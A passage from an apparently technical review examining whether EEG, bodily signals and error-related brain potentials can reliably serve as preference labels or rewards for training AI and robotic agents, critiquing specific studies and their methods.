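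They got better results with a Laplacian transform, which estimates the current flowing through the scalp at each electrode by comparing its signal with those of neighbouring electrodes. A distant muscle affects neighbouring electrodes almost equally, so its contribution largely cancels out. The transform kept contamination very low up to 100 Hz over the top of the head, where there is no muscle underneath. Combined with their best cleaning method, it almost eliminated muscle contamination over the whole scalp. They recommend at least 64 electrodes, twice as many as Moon and Lee had and far more than a convenient headset for annotators would have.

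### When the gamma does come from the brain

Some scalp gamma activity remains after muscle noise is carefully removed. Nottage, Morrison and colleagues (2012), in *A Novel Method for Reducing the Effect of Tonic Muscle Activity*, modelled individual muscle spikes and subtracted them from the EEG. In two groups of eight people, power between 65 and 85 Hz still rose over the left central area just after a movement, and the effect became clearer after the correction, as one would expect if muscle noise had partly hidden a real cortical response.

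Cortical gamma would still be a doubtful basis for preference labels. In the visual cortex, it depends strongly on image features such as contrast, size and pattern. If Moon and Lee's explanation is right, their gamma features measured the stronger contrast of HDR video, and a viewer who disliked that contrast might show the same response as one who liked it.

EEG can contain a lot of information about a scene without revealing anything about the viewer's opinion of it, as one experiment shows. In *Decoding real-world visual scenes from alpha and gamma band flicker evoked oscillations* (Dowsett, Martín Muñoz and Taylor, 2026), 20 people stood in six places and looked at views that included a distant landscape, a hallway and a blank wall. They wore glasses that darkened and cleared ten times a second. The researchers averaged the EEG over the 300 flickers in each half-minute recording to get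 a short waveform for each view.

They then tested whether a waveform matched an earlier one from the same view better than one from a different view. It did in 93% of comparisons on the same day and 82% on different days (medians across participants), compared with 50% expected by chance. When they kept only one narrow frequency band, 40 Hz worked best, at 80% on the same day and 70% on different days, but the unfiltered signal worked better.

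This gamma signal probably comes largely from the brain or the eye's own response to light, because averaging 300 segments removes most muscle activity that does not follow the flicker. It is less certain that the 40 Hz signal was a separate rhythm, because a 10 Hz wave with steep edges also contains energy at 40 Hz. Dowsett and colleagues think a separate rhythm and the 10 Hz wave both contributed.

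Nobody rated the views, so the experiment is evidence about decoding what people see, not what they like. A decoder that only identified the view would be no more useful to a reward model than one that recognised a film clip.

The waveforms also differed so much between people that Dowsett and colleagues could tell which of the 20 participants a recording came from. The median accuracy was 98% on the same day and 90% on another day, where guessing would give 5%. They note that an average over the whole group would be close to zero and meaningless. A decoder that learned these waveforms from other people would therefore be of little use for a new annotator. Gamma power, which measures the strength of the response regardless of the wave's exact shape, might transfer better. But it identified the scene less accurately than the waveform did, with 70% accuracy on the same day.

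Taste research shows a similar gap between identifying a stimulus and decoding whether someone likes it. In their review, *Observability of gustatory information in scalp EEG*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence that slow delta activity distinguishes tastes such as sweet and salty, but only weak evidence that any EEG feature reflects how pleasant a taste is. Even the delta result calls for caution, because swallowing and mouth movements affect the same frequencies.

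### If the decoder is reading smiles

If people smile at outputs they like, a decoder that detects smiling could still produce useful labels, whatever its designers think it measures. Soleymani and colleagues cite some support for this. McDuff and colleagues measured smiles through the webcams of people watching advertisements, and could tell fairly accurately whether viewers liked an advertisement and wanted to see it again. A muscle signal might also carry over to new people better than cortical gamma, because everyone smiles with the same muscles. That could partly explain why decoders transfer to new people on SEED.

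But then the label describes an expression, and expressions are often missing. In 301 of the 540 viewings in MAHNOB-HCI (56%), the researchers saw no usable expression, even though the videos were meant to evoke emotion. Soleymani and colleagues also found positive emotions easier to detect than negative ones, partly because smiles are a clear sign.

People also differ in how much emotion they show, and they behave differently alone, with friends or in front of an experimenter. Bao and colleagues tried to estimate film ratings from viewers' reactions, but found that individual reactions varied too much to be reliable, so they used the whole audience's reactions instead. SEED may understate this problem, since Zheng and Lu used a personality questionnaire to select extraverted people with stable moods because they responded more reliably to the films. Paid annotators would be a more mixed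 group.

Zheng and Lu describe EEG as more reliable and objective than outward signs such as facial expressions, a common argument for using it. If the decoder relies on facial muscles, it loses that advantage, because people can easily control their expressions. An annotator could smile out of politeness or to finish sooner, and a frown might mean concentration rather than dislike. For detecting smiles, a camera is cheaper and more comfortable than an electrode cap, though EEG could still help where filming the face is impossible or unwelcome.

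### Finding the source in a new dataset

Paralysis would give the clearest answer, but nobody is going to ventilate annotators to find out which poster they prefer. Several easier tests would together settle most of the question:

- Record the cheek, brow, jaw and neck muscles alongside the EEG, and train a decoder on those signals alone. If it does as well as the EEG decoder, there is little reason to credit the brain. In *Prefrontal gamma oscillations reflect ongoing pain intensity in chronic back pain patients*, the researchers put signals from jaw and neck muscles through the same analysis as the EEG. They also analysed the components they had discarded as artefacts, which is possible even in old datasets.
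- Train the decoder with and without frequencies above 30 Hz, and again with everything above 20 Hz removed, since muscle activity starts there. If accuracy stays the same, the decoder does not need gamma. A drop shows only that high frequencies matter, because removing them removes cortical gamma too.
- Check where on the head the useful signal is. If it grows stronger towards the temples, forehead and neck, muscles are the likely source. A signal that remains over the top of the head after a Laplacian transform is much more likely to come from the brain.
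- Use an eye tracker, and compare trials with similar numbers of eye movements. Without one, software can estimate microsaccades from the electrodes around the eyes. *A Brain-Computer-Interface for the Detection and Modulation of Gamma Band Activity* describes a method that subtracts the signal at the back of the head from the average of the eye electrodes, keeps 30 to 100 Hz, and looks for spikes more than two standard deviations from the mean. Moon and Lee recorded the eye electrodes needed for this.
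- Separate expression from preference by instruction. On some trials, people could smile or keep a straight face according to a random cue, whatever they think of the picture, and say afterwards which picture they preferred. A decoder that follows the cue is reading the face. One that still follows the preference has learned something more useful, although it would then need to pass the same test on people it was not trained on.

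## What heart rate, skin conductance and other bodily signals add

If an EEG decoder partly relies on muscle activity, a developer might prefer to measure bodily signals directly. A wristband or finger clip is cheaper and more comfortable than an electrode cap, and annotators could wear one for hours. But heart rate and skin conductance change slowly and mostly reflect how physiologically aroused a person is, so they are better suited to detecting fear or strain than to detecting which of two outputs someone prefers.

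### What drives each signal

The autonomic nervous system, which regulates the organs without conscious effort, largely controls these signals. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, and its parasympathetic branch slows the heart and helps the body recover. The table shows the usual response to a brief event, such as a loud sound or a picture.

| Signal | Main cause | Timing after the event | What else changes it |
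|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Both branches | Slows at 0–2 s, speeds up at 2–5 s, slows again at 5–8 s | Breathing, standing up, exercise, mental effort |
| Heart rate variability | Mainly the parasympathetic branch | Needs minutes of recording | Breathing, posture |
| Skin conductance | Sweat glands | Starts at 1–5 s, peaks at about 4 s | Heat, movement |
| Breathing | Brainstem and deliberate control | Breaths shortest at about 4 s, deepest at about 8 s | Speaking, exercise |
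| Skin temperature | Blood flow near the skin | Face cools for up to 15 s | Room temperature, shape of the hand |
| Pupil size | Muscles of the iris | Usually peaks within 1–2 s | Brightness, direction of gaze |

Skin conductance has a slowly changing level, with faster responses on top of it. Bach, Flandin and colleagues (2010), in *Modelling event-related skin conductance responses*, found that the fast response peaks 3.9 seconds after an event at the palm, 4.3 seconds at the fingers and 5.0 seconds at the foot. The start of the response varies more. In *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) Morphologies and Prediction of Engagement*, conductance began to rise 2.0 seconds into one video but 4.0 seconds into another.

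Skin conductance also fluctuates without any event. In one of Bach and colleagues' experiments, it varied 64% as much when nothing relevant happened as it did after the targets people were looking for. A single rise is therefore weak evidence that someone reacted to something.

The heart's response to an event is small compared with the normal variation in heart rate. The heart speeds up as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out. Paulus, Castegnetti and Bach (2016) note in *Modeling event‐related heart period responses* that this rhythm may dominate the recording. They could average it out over many repetitions, but a label from a single viewing has no repetitions to average.

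The same sympathetic reaction can cool or warm a fingertip, depending on its starting temperature. According to *Assessing the Effects of Nature on Physiological States Using Wearable Technologies*, sympathetic activity narrows the blood vessels and cools a fingertip that starts above 33.2 °C, but widens the vessels and warms a colder one. The finger in the earlier example of drift warmed from 32.0 to 33.6 °C, so the same reaction could have warmed it early in the session and cooled it at the end.

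The pupil reacts fastest, but its response to brightness is a serious problem when the outputs are pictures. Korn, Staib and colleagues (2016), in *A pupil size response model to assess fear learning*, explain that light and mental processes act on the pupil through the same final pathway. In one of their experiments, a small white cross turned red when people answered wrongly, and the researchers excluded those trials partly because the change in brightness might affect the pupil. The designer's two posters, one of moonlit snow and one of a dark road, differ far more in brightness than the two crosses. The pupil size measured by an eye-tracking camera also changes when the eye turns, so people in these experiments rested their heads on a support and looked at the cross.

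### When two reactions overlap

Suppose the designer sees picture A for three seconds, a grey screen for one second, and then picture B for three seconds. With the typical timings above, most of her response to A comes after A disappears.

| Time | Screen | Response to A | Response to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 s | Picture A | Heart slows, then speeds up; skin conductance starts to rise | None |
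| 3–4 s | Grey | Heart is still fast | None |
| 4–6 s | Picture B | Skin conductance peaks at 4.3 s; heart starts to slow again | Heart slows |
| 6–7 s | Picture B | Heart is still slow | Heart speeds up |
| 7–9 s | Grey | Breathing is deepest at 8.1 s | Skin conductance peaks at 8.3 s |
| 9–15 s | Grey | Signals are recovering | Heart slows again; breathing is deepest at 12.1 s |

Between 6 and 8 seconds, A's response slows the heart while B's speeds it up, so the two may partly cancel out.

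For skin conductance, software can separate the responses if it knows when each picture appeared. Bach and colleagues played pairs of sounds 2, 5.5 or 9 seconds apart and found that the two responses simply added up. If h(t) is the usual shape of a response and B appears four seconds after A, the recording is

y(t) = a·h(t) + b·h(t − 4),

where a and b are the strengths of the two reactions. Say a is 1.0, b is 0.6, and half of A's response is still there when B's peaks. The recording then shows 1.0 at the first peak and 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 at the second, so B appears to have caused the stronger reaction. Subtracting what remains of A gives the correct answer, provided that the shape h fits this person. A single shape for everyone explained only about half of the variation in the recordings.

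Waiting longer between pictures reduces overlap between responses but slows labelling. Bach, Gerster and colleagues (2016), in *A linear model for event-related respiration responses*, left at least 40 seconds between events because skin conductance and heart responses can take over 30 seconds to fade. Breathing responses take 15 to 25 seconds. At one picture every 40 seconds, an annotator could compare only 45 pairs an hour.

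Text is harder because no single moment in a ten-second answer causes the reaction. If the designer reads a false claim after three seconds and a good joke after nine, her finger response to the joke peaks at about 13 seconds, when she may already be reading the next answer. An eye tracker could show when she read each sentence, but not when she understood it. In *Putative Markers of Repression in Patients Suffering From Mental Disorders*, people heard a sentence and then said what came to mind. They reacted to their own thoughts as these developed, so the researchers had to look for skin conductance responses between 13 and 34 seconds after the sentence.

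### Why the body shows arousal better than valence

The sympathetic nervous system prepares people to act in both pleasant and unpleasant situations, so a fan whose team scores and a driver who narrowly misses a fox can both sweat. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* reports that earlier research linked skin conductance and pupil size more closely to arousal, and heart rate and facial muscle activity more closely to valence.

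Heart rate is too weakly linked to valence to label single pictures. Paulus and colleagues showed 18 people 60 very unpleasant and 60 very pleasant pictures. The heart's initial slowing was about one and a half times as large for the unpleasant ones. Judging by their test statistic, the average difference was about 0.68 times its standard deviation across people, after averaging over the 60 pictures of each kind. If that variation came entirely from noise in single trials, the initial slowing would identify the unpleasant picture in a single pair only about 53% of the time. Other parts of the heart's response might help a little, but these pictures were among the most arousing in a standard collection, and ordinary outputs would be much harder to tell apart.

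Breathing seems to follow neither arousal nor valence. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, it did not differ between pleasant and unpleasant pictures, or between loud and quiet sounds. It changed more when people spotted a red plus sign and had to press a key than when they saw highly emotional pictures.

### Whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern

A combination of signals might identify an emotion even when each signal alone is ambiguous. Anger, for instance, could have a characteristic mix of heart rate, breathing and sweating that a decoder could learn once and then recognise in anyone. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in a meta-analysis of 202 laboratory studies. Changes from baseline are in standard deviations, and "n.s." means not significantly different from zero.

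| Emotion | Skin conductance responses | Heart rate | Breathing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.45 | 0.52 | 1.47 |
| Fear | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Disgust | 0.48 | 0.07 (n.s.) | 0.08 (n.s.) |
| Happiness | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Sadness | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Neutral | 0.15 (n.s.) | 0.21 (n.s.) | −0.09 (n.s.) |

Skin conductance responses increased about as much in happiness as in disgust. Breathing rate rose most on average in anger and fear, but the results varied widely between studies. Siegel and colleagues argue that this variation is part of emotion itself, because the body prepares for whatever a person is about to do. An angry person may shout, cry or freeze, and each requires a different bodily response.

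They also trained a classifier to identify the emotion, or the neutral condition, from the combined signals, and it was right 31.5% of the time. Guessing evenly among the six answers would be right 17% of the time, but anger accounted for about 31% of the emotion conditions in the meta-analysis (76 of 247), so always answering "anger" might have done about as well. The test was hard because the software had to fill in more than half of the measurements. It was easier in another respect, because the classifier used the average responses of whole groups, which are less noisy than one annotator's response to one output.

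Two earlier experiments give more direct evidence about whether a decoder would work on a new dataset. According to Siegel and colleagues, both used the same music and films and found bodily patterns that distinguished the emotions, but the patterns differed between the experiments. A decoder built on one experiment's pattern would probably do poorly on the other's participants. In a later study, *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, some bodily states occurred more often during certain emotional clips. But everyone watched the clips in the same order, so tiredness or the passage of time could have contributed to this result.

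### Comparing people with their own baseline

People differ so much at rest that raw values are hard to compare. Suppose one person's heart rate rises from 60 to 66 beats per minute and another's from 80 to 82. The second person has the higher heart rate, but the first has the larger increase. Many researchers therefore subtract a resting baseline. Others also divide by how much the person's signal normally varies:

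z = (value − person's average) / person's standard deviation.

If those averages are 60 and 80 and the standard deviations are 6 beats and 1 beat, the z-scores are 1 and 2, so the second person now has the stronger reaction. Both corrections can be made without labelled data, but they don't help if the signal moves in opposite directions in different people.

Normalising can make a response easier to detect without making its meaning clearer. When Bach and colleagues standardised their breathing data this way, the general increase in breathing depth after an event became statistically significant, but breathing still did not distinguish loud from quiet sounds.

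A resting baseline can also mislead. Siegel and colleagues found that even neutral tasks raised systolic blood pressure by 0.32 standard deviations, so part of an apparent emotional reaction may come from just doing a task. A short baseline may still include the body's response to the previous stimulus. In the HDR video study, the grey screen before each clip lasted ten seconds, and skin conductance may need longer than that to recover.

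### A reward from a driver's pulse

Bodily signals have worked better as a source of reward when the aim was to avoid danger. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) had four people each drive a simulated car through a maze of walls and ramps for about 20 minutes, while an optical sensor on one finger recorded their pulse. When a person is startled or anxious, the blood vessels in the finger narrow and the pulse gets smaller. The drivers' pulses often shrank before a collision, as they saw it coming.

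They scaled each driver's pulse size from 0 to 1 and trained a neural network to predict it from the view through the windscreen. Once trained, the network could score new views without a driver or a sensor, just as a reward model scores new pictures. They then used reinforcement learning to train a driving agent with the combined reward

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse size,

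where λ (lambda) sets the weight of the task, such as driving fast. For example, let λ be 0.25. Speeding past a wall might have a task reward of 0.8 and a predicted pulse of 0.3, which gives 0.2 + 0.225 = 0.425. Driving more slowly in the open, with a task reward of 0.6 and a predicted pulse of 0.8, gives 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75. The agent therefore learns to keep away from walls before it has hit many of them.

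Across ten training runs per setting, agents trained with a suitable mix of the two rewards learned faster and went longer without crashing than agents trained with the task reward alone. A λ of about 0.25 worked well. With the pulse reward alone, the agent stayed safe by hardly moving. In another version, the agent started with only the pulse reward and gradually switched to the task reward, and it drove even longer before crashing.

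McDuff and Kapoor also checked whether the network had only learned the distance to the nearest wall. They replaced the predicted pulse with a reward calculated from the exact distance, and the agent did worse. They think the network had also learned about other dangers, such as turning at high speed.

It is less clear how well the network predicted the pulse itself. Its typical error on the last quarter of each recording was between 0.10 and 0.19, and the paper compares this only with random guesses. If those guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.18 for the first driver, slightly lower than the network's 0.19. The main driving results use that driver's network, although the other networks gave similar results. The reward may have helped because it was generally lower near obstacles, even if it estimated pulse poorly.

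The experiment did not test the networks on new drivers. This matters less than it would for preference labels. Nearly everyone wants to avoid hitting a wall, so a reward learned from a few people can suit the rest.

*Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* (2019) uses positive facial expressions to reward an agent for exploring. *Optimizing Autonomous Driving for Safety* (2024) describes a system that would use pulse, skin conductance and temperature from a wristband as feedback for a driving model. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) recorded EEG from 20 people in a driving simulation and trained software to predict their brain responses. Adding these predictions to the reward made simulated driving safer, but each of the two traffic scenarios had its own prediction model.

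### Threat, strain and engagement

Bodily signals are most promising where arousal itself is informative. A passenger's skin conductance could show that an automated car brakes too late, even if the passenger never complains. In virtual reality or a long game, rising arousal could show which moments to ask the person about, though they would still have to say whether they were thrilled or frightened.

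Strain and engagement are harder to tell apart. *Enhancing Online Learning by Integrating Biosensors and Multimodal Learning Analytics* (2025) cites research linking a higher heart rate to mental effort and engagement, and a falling heart rate to fatigue. A student's heart may therefore beat faster because an explanation is absorbing or because it is badly written. Signs of fatigue could still help decide when an annotator needs a break or which of their choices to check.

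Everyday satisfaction seems to show up much more weakly in these signals. In *Relationships between subjective experience, electroencephalogram, and heart rate variability*, Moriya, Machida and colleagues (2024) recorded EEG and heart rate variability from 30 women as they looked in a mirror for two minutes after each step of putting on make-up. The women's confidence rose and their negative feelings fell from step to step, but neither signal explained any further variation in these ratings.

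Two competent answers to a tax question are likely to cause even smaller differences in bodily signals. If the designer's skin conductance rises slightly during the second answer, she may have found it clearer, noticed a mistake, or started worrying about her own tax return.

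## Rewards from brain responses to an agent's mistakes

An obvious mistake causes a much clearer reaction than two competent answers do. If a person tells a robot to turn right and it turns left, the person's EEG changes within about half a second. Researchers call this change an error-related potential and have used it to reward robots and game-playing agents. It is easier to decode than perceived quality or emotion, and some decoders work on people they were not trained on. But the response depends partly on how unexpected the mistake was, and people can dislike an output that contains no mistake.

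### When and where the response appears

*Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) reviews several kinds of error response. When people press a wrong button themselves, the voltage over the front and centre of the head dips 50 to 200 milliseconds later. This dip probably originates in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the brain that helps to monitor performance. A rise usually follows at 200 to 500 milliseconds, slightly further back on the head. The timing differs when people watch a machine make the mistake. In one experiment with a moving cursor, researchers found a positive peak at 200 milliseconds, a negative one at 260 and another positive one at 330. With robots, researchers found only a positive peak at 300 milliseconds and a negative one at 400.

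Researchers get these curves by subtracting the average of trials without errors from the average of many trials with errors. The peaks varied so much, even between similar experiments, that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues could not define a typical shape for each kind of error. A decoder trained on one task may therefore use the wrong time window for a peak in another.

A sudden error is still easier to decode than a lasting opinion because, as with a sudden drop in video quality, researchers know which second of each trial to examine. They can also mix errors and correct moves at random, a few seconds apart, so that a decoder can't use slow drift in the signal to tell them apart. The brain's response to an error consists of slow waves, so researchers can filter out everything above 10 or 20 Hz, including most muscle activity. Eye movements can still interfere, because someone who expects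 the robot to go left may glance there before following it to the right.

### Turning a probability into a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and receives numerical rewards. The task itself may provide a reward only rarely, for instance when a robot arm finally sets a can down in the right place. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. With EEG, the total can be

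r = r_task + α × r_EEG, where r_EEG = 0.5 − p.

Here p is the decoder's probability that the observer saw an error, and α is the weight of the EEG reward.

Suppose the arm swings towards a bottle but has not hit it yet, so r_task is 0. The decoder estimates the probability of an error, p, at 0.8, and α is 0.3. The reward for this step is 0 + 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.09. If p were 0.2, the reward would be +0.09. If p were 0.5, meaning the decoder rated an error as likely as not, the EEG would add nothing to the reward.

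Many of these small rewards will be wrong, but an agent makes similar moves repeatedly, so random mistakes in the rewards partly cancel out. If the decoder returns 0.8 after three quarters of the bad moves and a quarter of the good ones, and 0.2 otherwise, bad moves earn −0.045 on average and good moves +0.045, which is enough to learn from. Systematic mistakes don't cancel out, so if standing still never causes an error response, the agent can collect rewards by doing that.

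Small rewards can also add up to more than the reward for finishing the task. If finishing is worth 1 point, twelve harmless moves at +0.09 each are worth 1.08, so an agent could score higher by making them than by finishing. The weight α therefore can't be too large.

### A robot that learned three gestures

In 2017, a group in Bremen used error-related potentials as a robot's only source of reward. Seven people made hand gestures to control a simulated robot arm, which had to learn whether each of three gestures meant left, right or forward. The robot received a reward of 1 if the decoder found no error response after a move, and 0 if it found one. The decoders' balanced accuracy averaged 91% while the robot was learning. With a real arm, it averaged 90%, and individual results ranged from 73% to 98%. The simulated robot made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session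 than in the first.

Missed errors did more damage than false alarms because each one gave the robot a full reward for a wrong move. To make misses rarer, the software checked two slightly shifted stretches of EEG and gave the reward only if neither contained an error response.

This experiment had two strengths that many later ones lack. First, people watched the robot while it learned, and their responses changed what it did next. Second, with the real arm, people chose the gestures freely, so only they knew whether a move was right. The EEG therefore supplied information that the software did not already have, as a preference label must.

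Before the robot could learn from a person, that person had to watch 360 moves with known errors for calibration. This took 24 minutes with the simulated arm and 48 with the real one. The robot had only three actions to choose from and had already practised on another person's gestures with perfect feedback.

### One decoder for several games

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a decoder needs new calibration for every task. Five people watched an agent play three simple grid games, making one move every 1.5 seconds. In Wobble, the agent moves a cursor left or right towards a target. In Catch, it has to position a cart under a falling egg, and in Maze, it looks for a path to a fixed goal.

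Decoders trained and tested on Maze had an average AUC of 0.89. On the same game, decoders trained on Catch reached 0.81 and those trained on Wobble reached 0.69. The Catch and Wobble decoders were tested on a new game, but on the same person they were trained on. This could still be useful, since an annotator might calibrate a decoder once on an easy game with known errors and then use it on outputs that nobody has judged. However, all three games have a visible target, like the cursor grid in the first section and unlike a poster.

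The researchers then penalised the Maze agent whenever the decoder detected an error. With feedback on every move, the agent learned about 2.25 times as fast as without EEG, according to their poster, *Playing Games with Implicit Human Feedback* (Agarwal, Xu and colleagues). Full feedback took about 2,070 responses per training run, or 52 minutes of watching, but each person's session with a game lasted less than 15 minutes, so the researchers must have reused responses or simulated some of them. This is less of a problem in a small maze, because software can reuse a person's response to exactly the same move.

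Their more practical method works much like a reward model. People watched 20 games before training began, and the researchers then fitted a function that scores every possible move, choosing parameters that made moves probable if they drew no error response and improbable if they did. The function then supplied the agent's rewards without further EEG. This method took about 506 responses per person, 76% fewer than full feedback. The poster reports the same 2.25-fold speed-up.

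Xu and colleagues also reduced the weight of the EEG reward as training went on:

weight = 3e^(−episode/80).

It starts at 3 and falls to 1.1 after 80 episodes and 0.15 after 240. The EEG therefore guides the agent early in training, and the task reward determines how it plays by the end. Another option is potential-based shaping, which assigns a value to each situation and rewards only changes in that value. The agent can't gain extra reward by cycling through the same situations, and the shaping doesn't change which strategy is best.

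The researchers argue that EEG can be more accurate than asking people. They had online workers press one key for correct moves in a maze and another for wrong ones, with 1.5 seconds per move. Workers who answered at least half the time recognised 74% of the correct moves and 53% of the wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 64%. In a separate analysis of 12 people's EEG, the decoder averaged about 72%.

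The comparison favours EEG because the workers had little time to label each move. Most of them thought they would need 1.5 to 3 seconds, or longer, to label every move correctly, and missed moves apparently counted against them. EEG may well be better when feedback has to keep up with a fast agent, but someone comparing two posters can take five seconds.

### A robot arm and recordings of a robot's head

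In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated arm to move a can to a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box and other obstacles. By the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the EEG reward, compared with 54% with a detailed hand-designed reward and 0% with the task reward alone.

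In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) used a similar arm and the formula above to compare different weights for the EEG reward.

| Weight α | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

A weight of 0.3 did best, but results varied by about 40 points either way, so the ranking of the smaller weights means little. In the earlier paper, 0.7 did best out of three weights, so developers can't reuse a good weight from one set-up in another. At 0.5 the arm had the fewest collisions but also the fewest successes, which suggests it had become too cautious.

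Both papers tested their decoders on held-out people, training a decoder for each of the 12 participants on data from the other 11. The earlier paper reports accuracies of 70% to 90% for most people, though a few were barely above chance. These figures are less impressive if errors were uncommon. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list an error rate of 35% for the experiment behind the recordings, so a decoder that never reported an error would be right 65% of the time.

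However, nobody watched the arm, because the EEG came from a public dataset by Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), in *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*. In that task, according to Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, people pressed a key to indicate a direction, and a robot turned its head either that way or another. Kim's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, describes simulating live feedback with these recordings. At one two-second recording per step, the first experiment's 150,000 training steps would need 83 hours of EEG per person, so the software must have replayed the same recordings many times.

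The software therefore had to pair each movement of the arm with someone's response to a robot's head, and neither paper explains how it did so. It may have played the recordings in their original order, as the later paper's description suggests. If so, the EEG reward was unrelated to the arm's movements. A move towards the bottle was as likely to get a "correct" recording as an "error" one, and any improvement came from chance or a side effect of random rewards, such as more exploration.

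Alternatively, the software may have scored each move itself and picked an "error" recording when the move was bad. The arm could learn from that, but only because it would be receiving the simulator's true reward through a noisy decoder. An 80% accurate decoder would have the same effect as reversing one in five correct labels at random. The experiment would show that reinforcement learning tolerates noisy rewards, but not that an observer's brain can guide an arm.

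Neither version supports the earlier paper's larger aim of teaching a robot how far from obstacles people prefer it to stay, because a person's response to a turning head doesn't contain that preference. Repeating the training with the decoded values shuffled would at least distinguish between the two possibilities. If the arm learned just as well from the shuffled values, the original EEG reward carried no information about its moves.

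### Blood oxygen instead of voltage

*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) instead of EEG. A headband shines infrared light through the forehead and measures changes in blood oxygenation in the prefrontal cortex. fNIRS is less sensitive to movement than EEG, but its signal lags behind brain activity by five to seven seconds, so it can't isolate the response to a single wrong move.

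The researchers recruited 25 people, who watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. When people watched, software made the agent perform badly in some episodes, and decoders then had to recognise how well it was doing. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the six combinations of task and role (watching or controlling). F1 combines the share of true cases that a decoder finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

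| Performance levels | Known people | New people | New people, after calibration | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Three | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Without calibration, the decoders did no better than guessing on new people. Calibration used 20% of the new person's recordings, less than a minute per task. According to the paper, it raised F1 by a relative 17% for two levels and 41% for three. But the two-level average rose by only about 0.06, a relative gain closer to 13% going by the paper's table, and the three-level score was below chance before calibration.

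Even this modest benefit may be inflated. The researchers cut the signal into overlapping windows of five to seven seconds, starting a new one every second or two, and describe no gap between the calibration and test windows.

The study did not train an agent on the decoded signals. Watching the agent was less tiring than controlling it, as the researchers had hoped, but participants described it as boring, and the researchers suspect that the boredom weakened the signals. An annotator who only looks at hundreds of pictures could easily get bored too.

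### Predicting a driver's response from the road

An agent doesn't need live EEG if a model can predict the brain's response from what the person sees. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* took this approach with the response to sudden braking. Participants drove in virtual reality behind a car that braked unpredictably. The researchers recruited 32 people but kept data from only 20 because the others felt motion sick or did not engage with the task.

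About 390 milliseconds after the car ahead braked, the drivers' EEG showed a P300, strongest over the front and centre of the head. The researchers used a threshold to divide the braking events into large and small responses, with about half in each group. They then trained a neural network to predict the group from three successive images of the scene, and it was right 82% of the time.

When they trained a driving agent, they subtracted the predicted probability of a large response from its reward at every step. A scene with a probability of 0.9 reduced the reward by 0.9 points, and a collision reduced it by 100. The agent therefore lost points even before it hit anything, for getting into situations like those that had caused large responses.

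The network can return only one probability for a scene, even if one driver responds strongly to it and another does not. This would be a problem for matters of taste, but drivers largely agree about danger, which also helps the pulse-based reward in the previous section.

According to the supplement to *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, the researchers divided the events at random, so the same drivers appeared in training and testing. The 82% therefore does not measure how well the network predicts a new driver's response. The network receives only the scene, so it can't recognise anyone's EEG, but it might recognise a driver's habits, such as how closely they follow the car ahead.

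Unusually, the researchers compared their method with explicit preferences. Three people made 2,000 choices between pairs of two-second driving clips, which took about ten hours, and the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on those choices. The table shows driving scores out of 100, averaged over five training runs.

| Reward | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 16 | 45 |
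| Explicit preferences | 66 | 49 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 | 57 |

The brain-based reward scored highest in both scenarios, but results varied widely between runs. In the braking scenario, its 13-point lead over explicit preferences has a standard error of about 22 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of human data seem to have helped with braking, but it is unclear which helped more.

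### Error decoders without calibration

The decoders in the robot-arm studies worked on most new people without calibration, at least for the turning head. Xavier Fidencio (2024), in *Adaptive brain-computer interfaces based on error-related potentials and reinforcement learning*, trained a decoder only on simulated EEG, in which the error responses varied in a controlled way. It did about as well on real people as a decoder trained on recordings of other people, and it showed promise across different datasets. Since simulated data are easy to generate, a developer could include error responses with many possible delays and shapes, which might help with the variation between tasks.

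Xavier Fidencio also asks whether every error produces a measurable signal on the scalp, because some participants show no clear response. If 30% of errors produced no such signal, no decoder could detect them, however much training data it had.

Iturrate and colleagues avoided calibration in a different way, as Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe in their review. Eight people watched a cursor, each with one of several possible targets in mind. For each possible target, the software identified which moves would have been errors and checked how well the EEG fitted that pattern. Responses to errors and correct moves separate cleanly when the moves are labelled using the right target, so the software learned the person's goal and their error response at the same time.

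The method reached the first correct target after an average of 165 steps, compared with 306 for ordinary calibration. It also reached more wrong targets, an average of 1.5 compared with 0.1. It needs a short list of possible goals. A developer could perhaps list a few tastes, such as "prefers simple pictures" or "prefers bright ones", and check which best matches an annotator's responses, but few real preferences would fit such a list.

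### Surprising, wrong or not preferred

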